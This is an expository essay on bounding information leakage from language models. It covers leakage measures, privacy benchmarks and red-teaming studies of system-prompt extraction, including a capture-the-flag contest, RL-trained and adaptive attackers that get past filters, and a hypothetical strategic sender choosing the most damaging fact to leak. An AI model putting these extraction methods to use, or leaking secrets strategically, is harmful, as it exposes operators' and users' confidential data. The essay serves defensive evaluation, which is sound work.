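# How far simulated attacks can bound information leakage from language models

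## What it means for a language model to leak a secret

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. Companies now use these models as assistants with access to material that only some people may see, such as calendars, passwords, health records and negotiating limits. Here, a secret is any value or fact that the model has access to and that a given observer must not learn. The adversary is anyone who tries to learn the secret from the model's output, by asking for it or by inference. The model leaks when the adversary knows more about the secret after seeing its output than before.

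People who must vouch for such a system usually test it by simulating attacks and seeing what they obtain. How much this test can prove depends on how secrets get into the answers and how one defines the amount leaked.

### Where the secret sits and who reads the answers

A secret can sit in the model's context or in its weights. The context is the text the model works from when it answers, which can include the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, documents fetched by a search tool, and notes from earlier conversations. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they retain some of the training text. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes information in the weights from information in external systems such as databases and search indices.

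Context secrets are easier to test for leakage than weight secrets, because the operator usually knows the secret and can replace it with another value to see whether the model's answers change. A weight secret is present in every copy of the model. The developer may not know it is there, and would have to train another model to find out how the original would have answered without it.

Training data leaks and context leaks also differ in who sees the data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classify privacy incidents by whose data leaks and who sees it. When a model repeats its training data, the victim may be a user whose conversations were used for training or a bystander whose details were on the web, and the viewer may be an ordinary user who meant no harm. When a model leaks its context, the victim is typically the user it serves, and the viewer is a malicious third party.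 Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that if an assistant writes emails and text messages, an adversary may only need to be able to correspond with it.

Research has covered these cases unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. Less than 8% dealt with three other subjects, one of which was context leakage through agents (models that act on a user's behalf).

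### Disclosure and inference

Suppose a holiday-rental assistant has the door code 4071 in its context, with an instruction to give it only to guests who have booked. A stranger asks for a rhyme about the house that uses every number in the assistant's notes, and the rhyme contains the words "four, nought, seventy-one". This is a disclosure because the secret itself appears in the output, though in a slightly altered form.

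Suppose an estate agent's AI assistant has a note in its context saying that the seller of a flat listed at 450,000 euros would accept 380,000. A buyer asks for some recent sales nearby. The assistant lists five real ones, four of them between 370,000 and 390,000, although more expensive flats sold just as recently. The answer doesn't mention the seller's lowest price, but a buyer who has seen how the assistant answers for other flats has a reason to bid low. This is an inference leak, in which the output makes some values of the secret more likely than others without stating it.

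Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, sketch a similar case in which a company's assistant is told not to mention that the company is low on capital, then fills a report on an unrelated topic with phrases about running out of money. Avoiding the subject can also leak the secret, because a reader can notice a conspicuous absence. Experiments on current models have found both kinds of leak.

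A check that searches the text for the secret will catch the door code but miss the flat. Fairoze and colleagues observe that the judges in privacy benchmarks check only whether the wording of an answer states the secret verbatim, paraphrases it or directly implies it. But the output channel is everything the adversary can observe, which may also include the answer's length, formatting and timing, the token probabilities that some interfaces report, and the calls an agent makes to other software. To exploit an inference leak, the adversary needs a decoder, which is a procedure or trained model that turns these observations into a guess at the secret.

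### Why nobody can list the traces in advance

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token from its whole context, including the secret. It then picks a token, adds it to the context and computes again. The secret can therefore affect every choice of word, example, order and length, and a small change early on can alter everything after it. We call this unpredictable output dependence. It is a by-product of training, and nobody specified how it should work or has a description of it. In an ordinary program, by contrast, an engineer can search the code for every line that reads a password and follow where the value goes.

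A list of forbidden traces is therefore never complete. A designer who blocks the door code, its digits in words and its digits backwards has still covered only the traces that somebody thought of. Verma and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as a paradox, because developers can predict how well a larger model will guess the next word on average, but not its specific outputs. Traces also vary between models. Fairoze and colleagues report that a large commercial model and a small open one expose the same value through different statistical patterns, so they fit a separate decoder to each. An instruction to keep the secret is itself part of the context, so it can change the pattern without removing it.

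Brute-force enumeration does not help either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible 300-token answers, too many to tabulate the probability of each under each value of the secret.

The remaining option is adversary simulation, which most of the field calls red-teaming, where people or other models test a system by attacking it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century, and then to the simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government during the Cold War, in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having teams attack classified systems and report the weaknesses. AI developers adopted it from computer security, and by 2023 the hacker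 conference DEF CON was hosting a mass public exercise against language models. The paper favours red-teaming but grants that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem.

### Measuring a leak

Knowing that some information leaked is not enough to judge whether the leak is serious. The most direct measure is how often an adversary would guess the secret correctly with only one guess.

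Write P(s) for the probability, before the model has put out anything, that the secret has the value s. The best guess is the likeliest value, so the guessing probability before the output is

V(S) = maxₛ P(s)

Write P(r | s) for the probability that the model puts out r when the secret is s. On seeing r, the best adversary names the s for which P(s)P(r | s) is largest. Adding up over all outputs gives the guessing probability afterwards:

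V(S | R) = Σᵣ maxₛ P(s) P(r | s)

The min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two:

L = log₂ [ V(S | R) / V(S) ]

Leakage is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the chance of guessing the secret correctly. It is zero for every starting belief about the secret only if the model's probability of giving each response r, P(r | s), is the same for every secret s.

An older measure, mutual information, counts the average fall in uncertainty:

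I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R), where H(S) = −Σₛ P(s) log₂ P(s)

H(S | R) is the same quantity computed once the output is known, averaged over outputs. For example, a randomly generated four-digit PIN has 10,000 equally likely values, or 13.3 bits of uncertainty, and a blind guess succeeds one time in 10,000. The table gives both measures for five ways a single answer might depend on the PIN.

| What the model puts out | Chance of a correct guess afterwards | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
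|---|---|---|---|
| The same reply whatever the PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A random four-digit number, but never the PIN | 1 in 9,999 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| The first digit of the PIN | 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| The whole PIN if it ends in 0, otherwise a stock reply | about 1 in 10 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| The whole PIN | 1 in 1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

An answer that rules out one value leaks almost nothing, while one that reveals the first digit makes the best guess ten times as likely to be right. That probability is still only one in a thousand, so it helps to report the difference between the probabilities before and after the answer, as well as their ratio. For the first digit, the difference is 0.09 percentage points. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) defines both measures.

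The figures in the table hold for one answer. A model that always avoids the PIN when asked for random numbers looks harmless there, but after 100,000 answers, fewer than one wrong value will be missing on average, so the adversary can look for the PIN among the missing values. Any statement about leakage must therefore specify how many answers the adversary may collect.

The two measures disagree on the fourth row. Mutual information rates that behaviour as less than half as leaky as giving away the first digit, although a thief with one try would succeed a hundred times as often. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) shows the same reversal with a 64-bit secret. A program that copies out nine of the bits leaks nine bits of mutual information and leaves the adversary a 2⁻⁵⁵ chance of guessing the secret in one try. Mutual information ranks another program as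 safer, although that program lets the adversary guess the entire secret more than an eighth of the time. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) explains the mismatch by noting that mutual information suits an adversary who can go on guessing indefinitely, while min-entropy leakage suits one who has a single try.

Even the one-guess figure is an average, so it doesn't show that the leak is total for someone whose PIN ends in 0. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) separates leakage over all the outputs a system might produce from leakage in one particular run, and gives both an average and a worst-case version of the former. The right version depends on whether a claim is about protecting a population as a whole or each person in it.

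Yes-or-no secrets need a different measure, because a leak may not change the adversary's best guess. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition, and an assistant's letters mention rest for 60% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. A letter that mentions rest raises the probability of the condition from 10% to 40%. "No" is still the better guess whether or not a letter mentions rest, so the guessing probability stays at 90% and the min-entropy leakage is zero. The letter would still be useful to an insurer. The usual measure for such secrets is advantage, the adversary's true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. An adversary who says "yes" whenever a letter mentions rest correctly identifies 60% of patients with the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those without it, for an advantage of 0.5. An advantage of zero is no better than chance. Fairoze and colleagues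 use this measure when they test whether a given fact about a user was in the model's context.

### Lower and upper bounds

All these formulas assume the best possible adversary, who knows P(r | s) for every output and every secret. Nobody knows all these probabilities for a language model, because it has too many possible outputs. A tester knows only how often one particular decoder guessed the secret correctly.

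That record gives only a lower bound on the leakage. If a decoder f guesses f(r) on seeing r, its success rate is Σᵣ P(f(r)) P(r | f(r)). Each term of that sum is at most the corresponding maximum in V(S | R), so no decoder's success rate can exceed the guessing probability. If a tester's decoder guesses the PIN correctly once in a thousand tries, over enough tries to rule out luck, the leakage is at least 3.3 bits. Better decoders, or a wider view of the output channel, can only raise this bound. Fairoze and colleagues worked from sampled text alone, and they note that someone with access to the model's internals might extract more.

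A decoder that fails gives a lower bound of zero on the leakage, which adds no information because leakage can't be negative. The PIN may be safe, or the answers may contain it in a form that this decoder doesn't detect.

An upper bound on leakage is a limit on how much any adversary of a stated kind can learn. Suppose ordinary software sits between the model and the adversary and passes on only a single "yes" or "no", always after the same delay. The sum for V(S | R) then has two terms, each at most the prior probability of 1 in 10,000, so the best guess succeeds with probability at most 2 in 10,000. This bound holds however the model's answer depends on the PIN and whatever decoder the adversary uses, including decoders nobody has invented yet. But it holds only under these conditions, and a second question or a varying delay would need a new calculation.

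Anyone who signs off on a confidentiality claim is asserting an upper bound on leakage, even if the claim doesn't state one. A successful simulated attack can refute that assertion, but a failed attack supports it only to the extent that there is another reason to think a better adversary would also have failed. Such a reason is hard to find when it is unpredictable how the model's outputs depend on the secret.

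## Deciding what must stay secret, from whom, and what a leak would cost

No experiment could refute the statement "our assistant keeps our negotiating position confidential", because it leaves open which facts make up the position, who must not learn them, and how much the assistant may improve an outsider's guesses. An assessor has to settle these points before simulating any attack, and the choices can change whether a model passes.

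For example, a manufacturer might use an AI assistant to email suppliers about an order for 50,000 machine parts. The assistant's context holds two secrets. One is the reserve price, the most the company would pay per part, which is a whole number of euros from 41 to 56. All 16 values are equally likely, so it has 4 bits of uncertainty and a blind guess is right one time in 16. The other is whether the company is short of cash, which has a prior probability of 10%. The adversary is a supplier.

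### What the supplier knows, asks and sees

Suppose the emails reveal only whether the reserve price is in the range 41–44, 45–48, 49–52 or 53–56 euros. A supplier with nothing else to go on can guess the price correctly one time in 4. A supplier who already knew the right range from last year's contract learns nothing from the emails. But a supplier who knew that the company only ever sets the price at 42, 46, 50 or 54 euros can work out the exact price from the same emails. The claim has to state what the adversary already knows, because "well informed" describes both of the last two suppliers, and the emails help only one of them.

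Background knowledge can also determine whether a leak changes what the supplier does. An email might be five times as likely when the company is short of cash as when it isn't. A supplier who initially saw a 10% chance of a shortage would then raise it to 36% and still think one unlikely, but a supplier who had heard a rumour and started at 40% would raise it to 77%.

In their experiments, Fairoze and colleagues assume an adversary that knows which model it is attacking and what contexts usually look like, but not the secret or the exact wording of the instructions. For numeric secrets, the adversary must also know the secret's length, because its decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. The attack also requires the operator's instructions to name the value to protect, because the decoder recovered nothing when they made only a general request for discretion.

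The claim has to state both the number of questions and whether the supplier can choose each one after seeing the last answer. Suppose the assistant sounds interested when a supplier suggests a price at or below the reserve price, and uninterested when the price is above it. One question raises the chance of a correct guess to 2 in 16. Four prices fixed in advance divide the range into five intervals, which raises the chance to 5 in 16. If the supplier instead uses each answer to halve the remaining range, four questions are enough to find the exact price.

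A company can limit only the questions that reach its own assistant. The adversary that Fairoze and colleagues describe first practises on the public model with made-up secrets, and only the model's provider could observe this practice.

Whether the assistant leaks a secret also depends on what the supplier can observe about its replies. Suppose the assistant checks the company's bank balance only when money is tight, and the check delays its reply by two seconds without changing the wording. A supplier in a live chat can infer the shortage from the delay, but one who receives emails in hourly batches can't detect the delay.

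### Which flows are permitted

The assistant can't keep every secret from everyone. When the company accepts a bid, the supplier learns that the reserve price is at least that high. When the company applies for a loan, its bank has to learn about the shortage. The claim must exclude these disclosures, or every useful assistant would fail it. Some formal methods therefore set a limit only on impermissible leakage, which is what the output reveals beyond the permitted disclosures.

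The usual guide to what is permitted is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from, however sensitive the information is. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists five parameters that describe a flow: the person the data is about, the sender, the receiver, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as under compulsion or for money. The company may tell its bank about the cash shortage to support a loan application, but the same sentence would be a leak if the receiver were a supplier, even with the other four parameters unchanged.

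*What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) describes a case from an OpenAI livestream in December 2024. The presenters asked ChatGPT to write a Secret Santa email from a list of people and the gifts they were to give. The email listed everyone's gifts for the whole group to read and reminded people to keep them a surprise.

### How two benchmarks decide that something leaked

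ConfAIde, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, first asks models how sensitive people would find various kinds of information and compares their ratings with those of human participants. Its harder parts require the model to write. In 270 short stories, one person confides in a friend, who later has a reason to tell a third person, and the model writes the friend's reply. The reply counts as a leak if it contains the confider's name, or if a second model that sees only the reply can say whom the secret is about. A majority of human annotators favoured disclosure in only 9 of the stories.

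ConfAIde also has 20 meeting transcripts in which colleagues discuss a secret about someone who joins later. The model writes a summary for all attendees, and a scoring program searches it for the secret's exact wording. GPT-4, the strongest model tested in 2023, leaked the secret in 39% of its summaries, but for 80% of the transcripts, at least one of ten summaries leaked it. The 39% figure suits a company that will send one summary, but the 80% figure is more relevant if it will keep generating them.

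Mireshghallah argued in her short 2025 talk that ConfAIde scores had stayed "basically flat" across newer models while coding and mathematics scores climbed. This is weak evidence about later models, because she was summarising a chart and also reported a fall from 95% for GPT-3.5 to 22% for GPT-4 on the stories.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants that remember facts about a user from earlier conversations. It has models write messages on behalf of ten fictional people, each with about 147 facts, to recipients such as a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 labelled which facts belonged in each message, answering repeatedly as three types of person: one who guards their privacy, one who weighs risks and benefits, and one who is unconcerned. The benchmark scores a fact only if all three agreed. For the average message, that leaves about 7 facts to share,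 84 to withhold and 56 unscored. The benchmark therefore measures flagrant violations and leaves out the disputed cases, where a company would most want guidance.

Its main score, Violation@5, covers the facts that the assistant should withhold from at least one recipient. It is the share of those facts that the assistant revealed to such a recipient at least once in five attempts per message. Because a model could avoid every violation by revealing nothing, a second score, completeness, measures the average share of necessary facts that the messages included. GPT-4o had the lowest violation score, 15%, but included only 44% of the necessary facts. GPT-5 had a violation score of 25% and included 57%, while Qwen-3 32B had a violation score of 69% and included 58%.

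GPT-5's violation rate also depended heavily on how much it was used. The rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached the full 25% only when GPT-5 attempted each task five times. Telling the model to be more careful reduced violations but also made it omit more of the necessary facts.

The scores depend just as much on what counts as revealing. The judge, another language model, was told to count a fact only if the message explicitly stated its entire value, so partial values and hints didn't count. The violation rates are therefore lower bounds. A decoder that Fairoze and colleagues trained on one of these profiles detected far more than a judge of this kind (an advantage of 0.319 against 0.058).

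*It Takes Two* (2026) reports newer scores for a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After 48 tasks, the released model had about 26% violations, and a version trained with a method called SELFCI had under 5%. That 26% is much lower than the 69% for the larger Qwen-3 32B. The original study found that larger Qwen models tend to do better, so the two papers probably used different set-ups. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided CIMemories for its main experiments, partly because many facts in a profile make sense only alongside others, and partly because the released data is missing a large part of its labels and is hard to reproduce.

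A good score may also no longer hold after the model is updated. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to show that further training that looks harmless, such as training for helpfulness, can make a model worse at distinguishing which memories to withhold. Evaluators therefore have to state which version of the model a claim covers.

### Why a few bits can do great harm

A limit on leakage restricts how much a supplier may learn, whatever the subject. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that such a limit doesn't necessarily limit the harm. He starts from Lampson's 1973 confinement problem, which asks how to stop a program from passing on the confidential data it works with. Where engineers can't close a channel, they traditionally reduce how much it can carry.

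An ordinary program that leaks a few bits of a customer's file doesn't pick out the most damaging ones. Schroeder de Witt considers a sender that can reason about consequences to identify the most damaging fact, and a receiver who would identify the same one. They don't need to use the channel to agree on a topic, so they can use all of its capacity for the answer, which may be a single yes or no.

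Suppose the manufacturer could limit its emails to leaking one bit in total, out of the 4.47 bits in the two secrets together. One bit about the reserve price would raise the supplier's chance of guessing it from 1 in 16 to at most 1 in 8, but one bit about the shortage would give the supplier the answer outright. Min-entropy leakage, a poor measure for yes-or-no secrets, would be only 0.15 bits for that complete leak.

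According to Schroeder de Witt, a leakage limit supports a conclusion about harm only if the assessor can also establish at least one of three side conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough background to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them, meaning the uncertainty H of that fact.

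An assistant with no plan to harm its company may still fail the first condition, because leakage can concentrate on the damaging fact without any strategy. Fairoze and colleagues placed several numbers in a model's context and told it to protect one. Their decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance but did no better than chance on the others. The note's contrast between strategic senders and ordinary programs may therefore understate the problem for language models.

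An assistant can meet the capacity condition and still reveal the shortage, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Suppose the assistant asks to pay later in half of its emails when the company is short of cash, and never at other times. One such email has a capacity of 0.32 bits, which is below 0.47, yet a supplier who reads the request knows for certain that the company is short of cash. Schroeder de Witt writes elsewhere in the note that limiting the harm would require the channel to carry almost no information about the fact.

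His argument has much less force where the harm is spread over many bits, as he grants, because ordinary limits on leaked information still protect such secrets. A thief who learns 10 bits of a random 128-bit encryption key still has only a 2⁻¹¹⁸ chance of guessing it. Ten bits are also too few to identify one company among a million, so they would barely help a competitor who wanted a list of 5,000 customers.

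### Weighting guesses by their damage

An assessor can also build the cost of a leak into the measure. In 2012, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith proposed gain functions for this purpose, and the resulting framework, g-leakage, is the one that Soares and colleagues extend. A gain function g(w, s) gives the adversary's gain from taking action w when the secret is s. The best expected gain before any output is

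V_g(S) = max_w Σₛ P(s) g(w, s)

and the best expected gain after seeing the output is

V_g(S | R) = Σᵣ max_w Σₛ P(s) P(r | s) g(w, s)

The guessing probability is the special case in which the action is a guess that gains 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

Suppose a supplier can make the part for 40 euros, and the company accepts any quote up to its reserve price. A quote of w euros then earns the supplier w − 40 euros per part if accepted, and nothing otherwise. With no information, the supplier does best by quoting 48 or 49 euros. A quote of 48 earns 8 euros per part with probability 9 in 16, or 4.50 euros on average.

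| What the emails reveal about the reserve price | Leakage (bits) | Chance of guessing it exactly | Supplier's expected gain per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 in 16 | €4.50 |
| Whether it is odd or even | 1 | 1 in 8 | €4.75 |
| Whether it is above 48 | 1 | 1 in 8 | €5.75 |
| The exact price | 4 | 1 in 1 | €8.50 |

Both leaks reveal one bit and give the same guessing probability, but over 50,000 parts, the odd-or-even leak costs the company 12,500 euros and the other costs 62,500 euros.

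Bits do limit expected gain in one important case. If no action can lose the adversary anything, so that g is never negative, replacing each P(r | s) in the formula by its maximum over s gives

V_g(S | R) ≤ [ Σᵣ maxₛ P(r | s) ] × V_g(S)

When all secrets are equally likely, the bracket is 2 to the power of the min-entropy leakage, so each bit can at most double the expected gain. This limit is more reassuring than the strategic confinement argument suggests, but it can be loose. For one bit about the reserve price, the limit is 9 euros per part, more than knowing the exact price is worth.

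The guarantee fails when a wrong move is costly. Suppose a supplier who demands payment in advance gains 200,000 euros if the company is short of cash, but loses 50,000 if it isn't, because the company takes its business elsewhere. If the supplier puts the chance of a shortage at 10%, the demand loses 25,000 euros on average, so the supplier doesn't make it and gains nothing. Now suppose the assistant sends the supplier one email, which asks for later payment half the time when cash is short and never otherwise. The supplier will see that request 5% of the time and can then safely demand payment in advance, for an average gain of 10,000 euros. The supplier's gain without the email was zero, so no multiple of it can bound the gain with the email. A small leak is most dangerous when the adversary needs to be fairly sure before acting.

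Someone still has to write the gain function. Schroeder de Witt points out that these frameworks take it as given, whereas strategic agents could pick whichever fact would do the most damage if leaked. A practical response is to list the damaging yes-or-no facts and set a separate leakage limit for each.

### The claim in full

For the manufacturer, a claim that an experiment could refute might read as follows.

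- The secrets are the reserve price, with 16 equally likely values from 41 to 56 euros, and whether the company is short of cash, with a prior probability of 10%. Neither is informative about the other.
- The adversary is any supplier, or any group of suppliers who pool their emails. They know the model, its instructions and everything in its context except the two secrets, and they can practise on their own copy without limit.
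- They send the assistant at most 20 emails in total, and can write each one after reading the earlier replies.
- They see the text, formatting, length and sending time of every reply, but no tool calls or token probabilities.
- The company may tell a supplier whether it accepts a formal bid. A manager decides this, separate software sends the answer, and what the answer reveals doesn't count as a leak.
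- After all the replies, the chance of naming the reserve price in one guess is at most 1 in 8, and no test for the cash shortage has an advantage above 0.05.
- The claim holds for the current version of the model and its current instructions, and lapses if either changes.

With the gains assumed above, the limit on the cash shortage caps a supplier's expected gain from demanding advance payment at 1,000 euros, though it still allows a supplier to detect one shortage in 20 with certainty. The limit on the reserve price is looser. Emails could reveal whether the price is above 48, costing the company 62,500 euros, and still satisfy the limit. A company that couldn't accept that loss would have to state the limit in euros.

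## Simulated attackers who ask for the secret

The most direct way to test a confidentiality claim is to ask the model for the secret and rephrase the request each time it refuses. This method tests only for disclosure, not for inference leaks.

### Planting a secret

Testers usually generate a random string as the secret, put it in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user's message) and tell the model never to reveal it. People or other models then try to get the string by talking to the model. Testers count an attack as successful if the exact string appears in a reply or the attacker submits it as a guess. Contests like this have a long history in computer security, where they are called "capture the flag" and the planted string is the flag.

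When the secret is a random string, there is little doubt about whether it leaked. A string of 16 characters, each chosen at random from the digits and the upper- and lower-case letters, has about 95 bits of uncertainty, so nobody will guess it by luck. The manufacturer's reserve price is easy to guess, so a tester would have to repeat the experiment with many different prices to tell leaks from lucky guesses.

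A search for the exact secret misses replies that leak it in disguised form, so *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) used a second language model to turn disguised replies back into plain text before scoring them. Contests in which attackers submit guesses mostly avoid this problem, because an attacker who can read a disguised reply can submit the original secret.

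The planted string also has no meaning, which limits what testers can infer about real secrets. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 2026) point out that a model might guard a credit card number differently from a code whose purpose nobody has explained. As with CIMemories, testers also have to check that the model remains useful.

### The average attacker and the best one

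A contest at the 2024 IEEE SaTML conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, shows how much the result depends on what one counts. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes its two phases. In the first, teams built defences for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Each defence had a system prompt and two filters that could alter a reply before the attacker saw it. One filter was an ordinary program and the other was a language model. Teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 after checking that the model remained useful for other requests.

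Teams then attacked each other's defences. They could practise freely against copies holding random secrets, then had a limited number of scored attempts to extract a fixed secret. Attackers held 137,063 conversations, of which 5,461 succeeded. Of the 65 attacking teams, 35 obtained at least one secret, and every defence failed at least once.

| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | Share with at least one success |
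|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 137,063 | 4% |
| One team attacking one defence | 1,186 | 51% |
| One attacking team | 65 | 54% |
| One defence | 44 | 100% |

All four percentages come from the same conversations. The first is an average over all attempts, most of which were experiments that failed. Someone vouching for one of these defences would need the last percentage, because a secret is lost once the best attacker has it, even if many others failed.

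Persistence explains part of the gap. If every conversation had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 conversations and a 99% chance in 116, the average number each team held with each defence it attacked. But only 51% of these team-defence pairings produced a success. Some of the shortfall arose because teams spread their attempts unevenly, but skill must have mattered too. Two of the three winning attack teams started with a general approach that worked on many defences, then adapted it to each one it failed against. For example, all three winning defences used decoy secrets, which attackers learned to recognise and discount.

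Attackers also succeeded more often in longer conversations. They succeeded in about 3% of conversations where they sent a single message and about 10% of those where they sent four or more. This difference may overstate the benefit of persistence, since attackers probably kept going when a conversation looked promising.

A much larger crowd has attacked Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. Lakera, a company that sells protection for language models, has run it since May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), written by Lakera employees, analyses 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players of a special version from late 2024, which randomly assigned players to different models and tasks. The hardest level combined a detailed system prompt with two filters. Of the players who reached it, only 2.9% got the password when the model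 was a general assistant, 6.3% when it summarised text and 6.4% when it discussed a fixed topic.

Pfister and colleagues propose measuring security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed. For the general assistant's hardest level, it would be 97%. This is more informative than a rate per message because it accounts for attackers learning from earlier replies. But it still describes the average attacker. If 100 people each had a 3% chance of obtaining one company's password, the probability that all of them would fail would be about 5%.

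The failure rate also depends on how soon people give up. Gandalf's players played for fun and sent fewer than eight prompts per session on average across all levels. A thief with money at stake would presumably try harder, but the company can limit the number of attempts. In a simulation based on the players' prompts, ending a session after three blocked messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every filter. This limit would help less against someone who can open a new account.

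### One secret in 363 models

The SaTML contest and this version of Gandalf each covered only two or three models. In a project called NEVAN, Serpa and colleagues tested the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They froze the list on 6 October 2026 at 363 models that read and write text. Each model received the same 16-character code and the same order to protect it. A researcher steered the attacker, an AI agent running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

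The agent obtained the code from 296 models, or 82% of the catalogue. Another 17 were unusable for the test, for instance because they produced only audio. The remaining 50 replied normally but never printed the code, and the study lists them as pending.

Most of the captures took little effort. Techniques prepared in advance captured 234 models, 213 of them with a single message. Methods from the research literature added two more, and the agent captured another 59 while running alone for about five and a half hours. The researcher then steered the agent through about 2,700 conversations with the remaining models and captured one more.

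The pending models include many of the strongest recent ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They withstood methods that worked on most of the catalogue, which Serpa and colleagues take as a sign that they follow the developer's instructions more reliably. But "pending" means only that one agent, working with one researcher, stopped finding attacks that worked. The exact-match rule also excluded partial leaks. One pending model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, leaked part of the code, and its behaviour might let an attacker use it as an oracle, which answers questions about the code without printing it. The "ultraspeed" variant of the same model did print the code.

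The captures also don't give a leak rate for any model. The agent moved on after a model's first leak, so a model that reveals the code in every conversation counts the same as one that revealed it once in 200. The models also faced different attacks, because the agent didn't try later techniques on models that had already leaked. The technique with the most first captures, 116, was also the one the agent tried first, which may explain its lead. Serpa and colleagues did not repeat attempts systematically, and they report no confidence intervals.

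A single capture is still enough to refute the claim that a model never reveals what its system prompt tells it to protect, and the study refuted it for 296 models. It recommends keeping secrets out of system prompts.

### Automated attackers

Skilled people are expensive, and even NEVAN's agent depended on a researcher for the hard cases. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024), first released as PrivAgent, instead trains a small open language model to attack. This attacker writes a message, the target replies, and a program scores how closely the reply matches the hidden system prompt. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, then adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring messages more likely.

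LeakAgent gives the attacker partial credit for partial leaks. Early in training, almost every message fails, so if only a perfect copy of the secret counted, the attacker would have no way to tell which failures came close. LeakAgent also rewards messages that differ from earlier successes, because the attacker could otherwise keep using one trick and miss other weaknesses.

Nie and colleagues tested LeakAgent on six models, using 58 system prompts that the attacker had not trained on. They sent each target the five best messages ten times and kept the reply closest to the system prompt. LeakAgent recovered more of the text than a set of 11 hand-written attacks on all six models. On GPT-4o, its similarity score was 0.745, against 0.471 for the hand-written set. Another program, which mutates messages at random, did slightly better than LeakAgent on one model.

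The researchers then attacked 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. Hand-written attacks succeeded on 75% of them and LeakAgent on all 12. When they added PromptGuard, a filter that screens incoming messages for attacks, the hand-written attacks all failed, while LeakAgent still succeeded on every application. A tester who had only the hand-written attacks would have concluded that the filter solved the problem. The sample is small, though, and because nobody outside the companies knew the real system prompts, independent researchers judged whether the recovered text fitted the application, which is a weaker criterion than an exact match.

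One defence, SecAlign, trains a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. It kept the similarity below 0.1 for every attack, even after the researchers reran the attacks against it, though it also made the model less useful on ordinary tasks. But LeakAgent's training is unstable and sometimes fails completely, depending on the random numbers it starts from. When an automated attack finds nothing, the search may therefore have gone wrong. Repeating it from several starting points reduces that risk.

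*Just Ask* (2026) describes a newer system that doesn't train the attacker's weights. The attacker is a coding agent that keeps a ranked list of attack patterns, tries them on the target, and updates the list with what it learns. On defended models, patterns that spread an attack over several messages gained 40% over single-message attacks, which fits the SaTML figures for longer conversations.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

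PromptGuard's failure is an example of a wider problem with testing new defences against published attacks. The people who wrote those attacks did not know about the defence, whereas a real adversary can observe it and change the attack. Published attacks also become less effective as companies learn to block them, which is why Pfister and colleagues consider fixed benchmarks too optimistic.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows the largest gap between fixed and adapted attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads and can make it send out private data. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each defence and refined it in a loop,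 proposing messages, scoring the results, and using the best ones to write the next batch. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Two of the defences work by marking or repeating the trusted parts of the prompt. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had all failed.

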